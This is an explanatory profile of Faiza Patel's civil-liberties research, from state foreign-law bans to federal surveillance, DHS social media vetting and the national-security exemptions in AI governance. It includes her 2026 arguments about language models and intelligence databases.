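In her third report from this period, Patel returned to her earlier field, international law. In 2010, 70 per cent of Oklahoma voters approved a state constitutional amendment that barred state courts from considering international law or sharia (Islamic religious law and teaching). Federal courts blocked it because it discriminated against Islam. Supporters elsewhere then promoted bills that restricted "foreign law" without mentioning Islam.

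*Foreign Law Bans* (Patel, Duss and Toh, 2013) reported that legislators in 32 states had introduced such bills by May 2013. Oklahoma, Kansas, Louisiana, Tennessee and Arizona had enacted them. The Brennan Center published the report with the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank where Matthew Duss worked.

American courts already refused to apply foreign rules that violated public policy, judging each rule by its effect in the case. The Kansas law went further and voided any decision based on a foreign legal system that would not give the parties the same fundamental rights as the US and Kansas constitutions. A judge might therefore have to assess a country's whole legal system to decide one contract or divorce. Louisiana's narrower law seemed to apply only when the foreign rule would violate someone's constitutional rights in the case at hand.

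Patel and her co-authors raised several constitutional objections to the bans. A state must normally honour judgments from other states, but the Kansas ban appeared to cover those that relied on foreign law it prohibited. Some bans might also cover international law, which binds state courts when the United States has accepted it. They also thought legislators were breaching the separation of powers by telling judges which legal sources they could consult. They thought the anti-Muslim motives of many supporters left the bans open to a First Amendment challenge, but they did not develop that argument in detail.

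Supporters of a ban pointed to a New Jersey case in which a trial judge refused a woman a restraining order against her husband, partly because of his religious beliefs about sex in marriage. An appeals court reversed the decision. The case shows that a judge can make this mistake and that existing law could correct it without a ban.

Most of the harm the report predicted had not yet happened. Its best example was *Soleimani*, a Kansas divorce case about a Muslim marriage contract that promised the wife a payment. The court rejected the contract mainly because of weak evidence, but suggested the foreign law ban might void such agreements. The ban's supporters said it protected women, but it could have left this wife worse off, because the contract would have given her more money than Kansas divorce law did.

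The authors urged legislatures to reject the bills and repeal the bans already in force. In November 2014, however, Alabama became the ninth state with such restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Hidden Costs of Alabama's Anti-Foreign Law Measure*.

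## What has she worked on since 2015, and how did AI enter her work?

Since 2015 Patel has worked mainly on federal surveillance and the data federal agencies gather about travellers, immigrants and protesters. AI entered this work gradually, because the agencies were already using software to search this data. In 2023 she began writing about the rules for AI itself.

### Her change of title

Patel became senior director between spring 2022 and December 2023. She and Levinson-Waldman still gave her title as co-director in an opinion article for The Hill that made the same case as her April 2022 report on homeland security. The earliest known use of the new title is in Patel's *AI Insight Forum* (2023), a written statement for a Senate meeting on 6 December 2023.

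She still shares the post with Goitein, who is also senior director, according to the Zolberg Institute's *Elizabeth Goitein*. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, once the program's deputy director, is now its director, so the Center may have added a level of management and passed some daily work to Levinson-Waldman. There is no published account of whether Patel's duties changed. Patel was writing about federal agencies and their data before she had the new title, and still does.

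### From the police to federal agencies

Some of her work on the New York police already concerned federal agencies. In an article listed in Defense One's *Author Archive*, she and Daniel Michelson-Horowitz objected that the CIA was teaching the police a "counterinsurgency mentality". Her next two reports dealt with the intelligence agencies directly.

She wrote *What Went Wrong with the FISA Court* (2015) with Goitein. Congress created this court in 1978 to decide whether the government could spy on a particular person, much as a judge decides on a search warrant. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, the court also approves general procedures, and the National Security Agency (NSA) then picks the foreign targets itself. Patel and Goitein argued that approving whole programs is not a proper job for judges, whom the Constitution empowers to decide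 concrete disputes. They wanted Congress to bring back individual court orders where Americans' communications were involved, and to let an outside lawyer argue against the government. Federal appeals courts have since upheld the collection itself, although in 2019 one of them treated later searches for Americans' messages as a separate constitutional question.

*Overseas Surveillance in an Interconnected World* (2016), which Patel wrote with Amos Toh and Goitein, is about spying that no court reviews. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs most surveillance abroad. Its looser rules made sense when few Americans' calls left the country, but their emails now routinely pass through foreign cables and data centres. Patel and her co-authors found that the order probably affected Americans' privacy more than the better-known programs did, and they asked the government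 to disclose how the order worked.

Patel also followed up her 2011 report on radicalisation with *Countering Violent Extremism* (2017), written with Meghan Koushik. They found that federal programs still relied on warning signs that research didn't support, and still concentrated on Muslims. They wanted the government to stop treating social services as a security tool.

Patel wrote *Extreme Vetting and the Muslim Ban* (2017) with Harsha Panduranga and Michael Price in response to President Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries. They found that visa screening was already strict and that deadly attacks by people who had slipped through it were very rare. They opposed the ban and the plan to question applicants more closely about their beliefs.

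By 2022 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had become her main subject. *A Course Correction for Homeland Security* (Patel, Levinson-Waldman and Panduranga, 2022) examined the department's two main roles in counterterrorism, working with local authorities and screening travellers and immigrants. It recommended that the department decide how to measure a program's success before starting it, and give its privacy and civil rights offices real power. *Stronger Rules Against Bias* (Panduranga and Patel, 2022) then proposed a new nondiscrimination policy for the department.

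### How officials judge a visa applicant's posts

In *Social Media Monitoring* (2019), Patel, Levinson-Waldman, Sophia DenUyl and Raya Koreh found that DHS was collecting posts from people it did not suspect of anything and reusing them for other purposes, with little evidence that this helped. They called for closer scrutiny of the monitoring programs.

A student applying for a visa from abroad would now go through roughly these steps:

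1. The student lists social media usernames on the application form. The State Department has required this since 2019, for accounts used in the previous five years.
2. Officials look up the accounts. In March 2025 the State Department told consular officers to review the social media of all student-visa applicants for terrorism-related grounds to refuse entry, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*.
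3. Software may pick out some people for closer attention. DHS has a system that uses secret algorithms to predict which travellers are threats.
4. A consular officer decides whether anything in the posts is a reason to refuse the visa.
5. The checks continue after the student arrives. The Brennan Center describes collection at nearly every stage of the immigration process, long after entry.

Patel thinks errors can enter at several of these points, starting with the search. In 2025 the State Department began using AI to search foreigners' accounts for people to deport, an effort known as "Catch and Revoke". In Democracy Now!'s *Catch and Revoke*, Patel said the system was probably a basic keyword search that would make "rudimentary mistakes". Such a search cannot tell a threat from a joke or a quotation. In 2012, for example, US border officers sent home a British tourist who had tweeted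 that he was going to "destroy America", by which he meant go partying.

A second source of error is judging what a post means. DHS once agreed to pay researchers $3.4 million to develop algorithms that would score accounts for "pro-terrorist" sympathies, a term loose enough to cover some political opinions. Such mistakes are also hard to discover, because a harmless student who is refused entry never gets the chance to prove officials wrong.

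The government argues that an application form contains only what the applicant chooses to reveal, while social media posts may show contact with a terrorist group or contradict the form. Pressure to check applicants' posts grew after December 2015, when a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The wife had entered the country on a fiancée visa. However, the FBI said she had expressed support for jihad in private messages, which a check of public posts would not have found.

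Patel argues that the government's own reviews found little benefit in social media screening. Her Senate statement cites a 2016 DHS brief on refugee screening, which concluded that even when other checks had flagged an applicant, social media showed no clear link to a security concern. In 2017 the DHS inspector general found that the department had not measured whether its pilot programs worked. Intelligence officials who used social media to vet visa applicants later concluded that it added "no value".

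This is good evidence against the claim that posts reveal dangerous people whom other checks miss. But much of it comes from early trials, and a department's failure to measure its results doesn't prove that the method fails. Agencies may also know of successes they can't publish.

In 2021, the White House budget office rejected a DHS plan to add social media questions to its immigration forms because the department had not shown that the benefits outweighed the costs, according to the Brennan Center. The Center had opposed the plan with 41 other organisations. But in February 2026, the government approved a new social media vetting rule for US Citizenship and Immigration Services, as Malleck reported in *How USCIS Aims to Expand Social Media Surveillance of Immigrants* (2026).

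### The exemption for national security

The earliest of Patel's eleven articles in Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive* dates from July 2023. That autumn the Biden administration was writing rules for how federal agencies use AI. A draft from the White House budget office required agencies to test systems that affect people's rights and to reduce the harm they might do. It exempted the intelligence agencies and all "national security systems", and let officials waive the requirements for some sensitive law enforcement systems.

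Patel told the Senate forum that this left out some of the uses most likely to hurt people. One of her main examples was the FBI's facial recognition system, which compares a photo with a database and returns up to 50 possible matches. The FBI had tested how often the system found a person who was in the database, but not how often it picked the wrong person. It reasoned that the system produced only leads, so there could be no false matches. Congress's audit office had criticised this in 2016. An investigator still has to choose among the 50 faces, and by 2023 almost none of the FBI agents using a similar commercial tool, Clearview AI, had training in it.

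Her other main example was a DHS intelligence office that compiled dossiers on racial justice protesters in 2020. The office used a tool called Tangles, whose maker says it can infer people's feelings from their posts and map their friends and family.

She asked Congress to apply the general AI rules to national security systems and to create independent oversight. She also wanted more public information about the systems, better ways for people to challenge decisions against them, and a privacy law that covered data the government gets from companies.

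Patrick Toomey argued for safeguards at the same forum on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union (*Statement of Patrick Toomey*, 2023). He and Patel then co-wrote *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, which Just Security published on 21 December 2023. They accepted that security agencies might need some exceptions, but wanted these to be narrow and public.

Most of the technology executives and former officials on the 21-person panel had mainly urged security agencies to adopt AI quickly. There is also a case for some secrecy, since a detailed description of a screening system can help people evade it. That is a reason to withhold certain details from the public, but not for an agency to skip the tests.

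### A new oversight body

In April 2024, Patel and Toomey published their plan for outside review in Just Security as *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*. They based it on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the federal watchdog that Patel had wanted to give work to in 2011. The board had published useful reports on NSA surveillance, but its remit was counterterrorism and it was tiny. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and every board member except the chair worked part-time.

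They proposed that Congress either enlarge the board or create a new authority. Its members would work full-time, and it would cover all AI in national security systems, from the decision to use a system to its operation. Agencies would have to tell it about each system and give it access to the models, training data and test results. It could recommend that an agency stop using a system but, like the NYPD inspector general, could not issue orders.

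The plan did not protect the members from dismissal. This proved to be a serious gap in January 2025, when President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members and left it without enough members to operate fully. A new authority built the same way would have the same weakness, however large its staff.

### Language models and intelligence data

Her most detailed work on AI is a pair of articles about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, published on 21 and 22 July 2026. In May the Pentagon had announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks. Anthropic was not among them. Its contract had ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it refused when the Pentagon asked to put its Claude model to "any lawful use". The Pentagon moved to blacklist the company, which sued.

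The Pentagon's chief technology officer said no extra restriction was needed, because law and policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans. In Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel replied that this depends on what counts as surveillance, and the government doesn't count buying data. The Supreme Court requires a warrant when the government compels a phone company to hand over a person's location history, and in June 2026 it extended this rule to short periods. Agencies say the rule doesn't apply when they buy similar data from a broker. US Special Operations Command, for instance, reportedly bought location data from a Muslim prayer app.

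Older software usually linked such records by a shared detail like a phone number. A language model can also identify people from what they write and how they write it. An analyst could ask it who in a dataset is likely to attend a protest.

The second article, Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), returns to the programs in her 2015 and 2016 reports. Section 702 had nearly 350,000 foreign targets in 2025, and the NSA also collects the messages of Americans in contact with them. Executive Order 12333 allows collection with no specific target. The NSA once used it to record almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and keep the recordings for 30 days. Three kinds of rule are supposed to protect Americans whose messages end up in these databases, and Patel argued that language models weaken each of them:

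- **Deletion:** agencies must delete most information about Americans after five years unless a senior official finds an intelligence reason to keep it. A model could write such reasons in bulk, and the official might approve them with little thought.
- **Masking:** intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label, and an analyst must make a formal request to learn it. A model could work out the name from the context, leaving no record of a request.
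- **Searches:** under Section 702, special limits apply when an analyst searches for an American by name, email address or a similar identifier. A model searches by meaning, so it could find the same person without anyone entering one.

The argument about searches is the strongest, because the rule depends on an action that a language model makes unnecessary. The masking argument is less certain because the studies she cites re-identified people in online accounts and interview transcripts, not in intelligence reports. None of this shows that the NSA has used models in these ways, and much of the relevant information is secret. Agencies could close part of the gap by recording every question put to a model and checking the answers for Americans' identities.

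Patel also warned that models produce false information and that analysts may trust them too much. This is compatible with her fear that models are too good at identifying people, because a model may be quite accurate about a person's politics and still be useless for predicting violence. Even a small error rate would affect many people if an agency used the model on millions.

She supports the Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bill that would tighten the rules on foreign intelligence. At a minimum, she wants Congress to require agencies to disclose how their models are trained and how well they perform, and to show that the three protections still work.

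Supporters of Section 702 worry about losing intelligence. The White House has called Section 702 one of the country's "most critical intelligence tools", according to CSIS's *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, credits it with helping to stop terrorist plots and catch spies. Patel accepts that having an AI model read intercepted messages could be valuable, but she objects that the same database holds a vast number of Americans' emails and calls.

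### Which rules are still in force

Several of the rules she criticised have gone, but the exemption for national security has survived.

| Rule | Her main objection | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing American AI Act (2022) | Exempts intelligence agencies | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 on AI (2023) | Left national security to a separate memorandum | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
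| Budget office guidance on AI (2024) | Exempted national security systems | The office replaced it in April 2025 and kept the exemption |
| National security AI memorandum and framework (2024) | Let agencies decide too much and relied on internal oversight | President Trump rescinded both on 5 June 2026 |
| Framework for commercially available information (2024) | Lets each agency decide which data are sensitive | Still in force in July 2026, with no repeal known since |
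| Section 702 | Exposes Americans' messages to searches without a warrant | Lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance can continue |
| Executive Order 12333 | Allows bulk collection without court review | In force |

The 2025 guidance kept some safeguards for other federal systems. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring each "high-impact" use of AI into compliance or shut it down, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* confirms that the guidance still excludes national security systems.

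Opinions differ on the memorandum that replaced Biden's. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed it for speeding up AI adoption and bringing in technical talent, while the privacy group EPIC, in *Government AI Use*, described it as removing guardrails. Patel objected that it promises to respect civil liberties but doesn't explain how. A more detailed framework was due in September 2026, and it is unclear whether the White House has issued it.

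Congress had still not renewed Section 702 in August. Surveillance under the law can continue until March 2027 because the FISA Court's existing approvals last until then, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check*.

### Her role at Just Security

Patel is on Just Security's board of editors and contributes to the site regularly. The site doesn't describe her editorial duties or say when she joined the board. On 24 November 2026, her Just Security biography still listed her as senior director at the Brennan Center. That page is out of date about her UN post, but the Brennan Center's staff biography also lists her as senior director.
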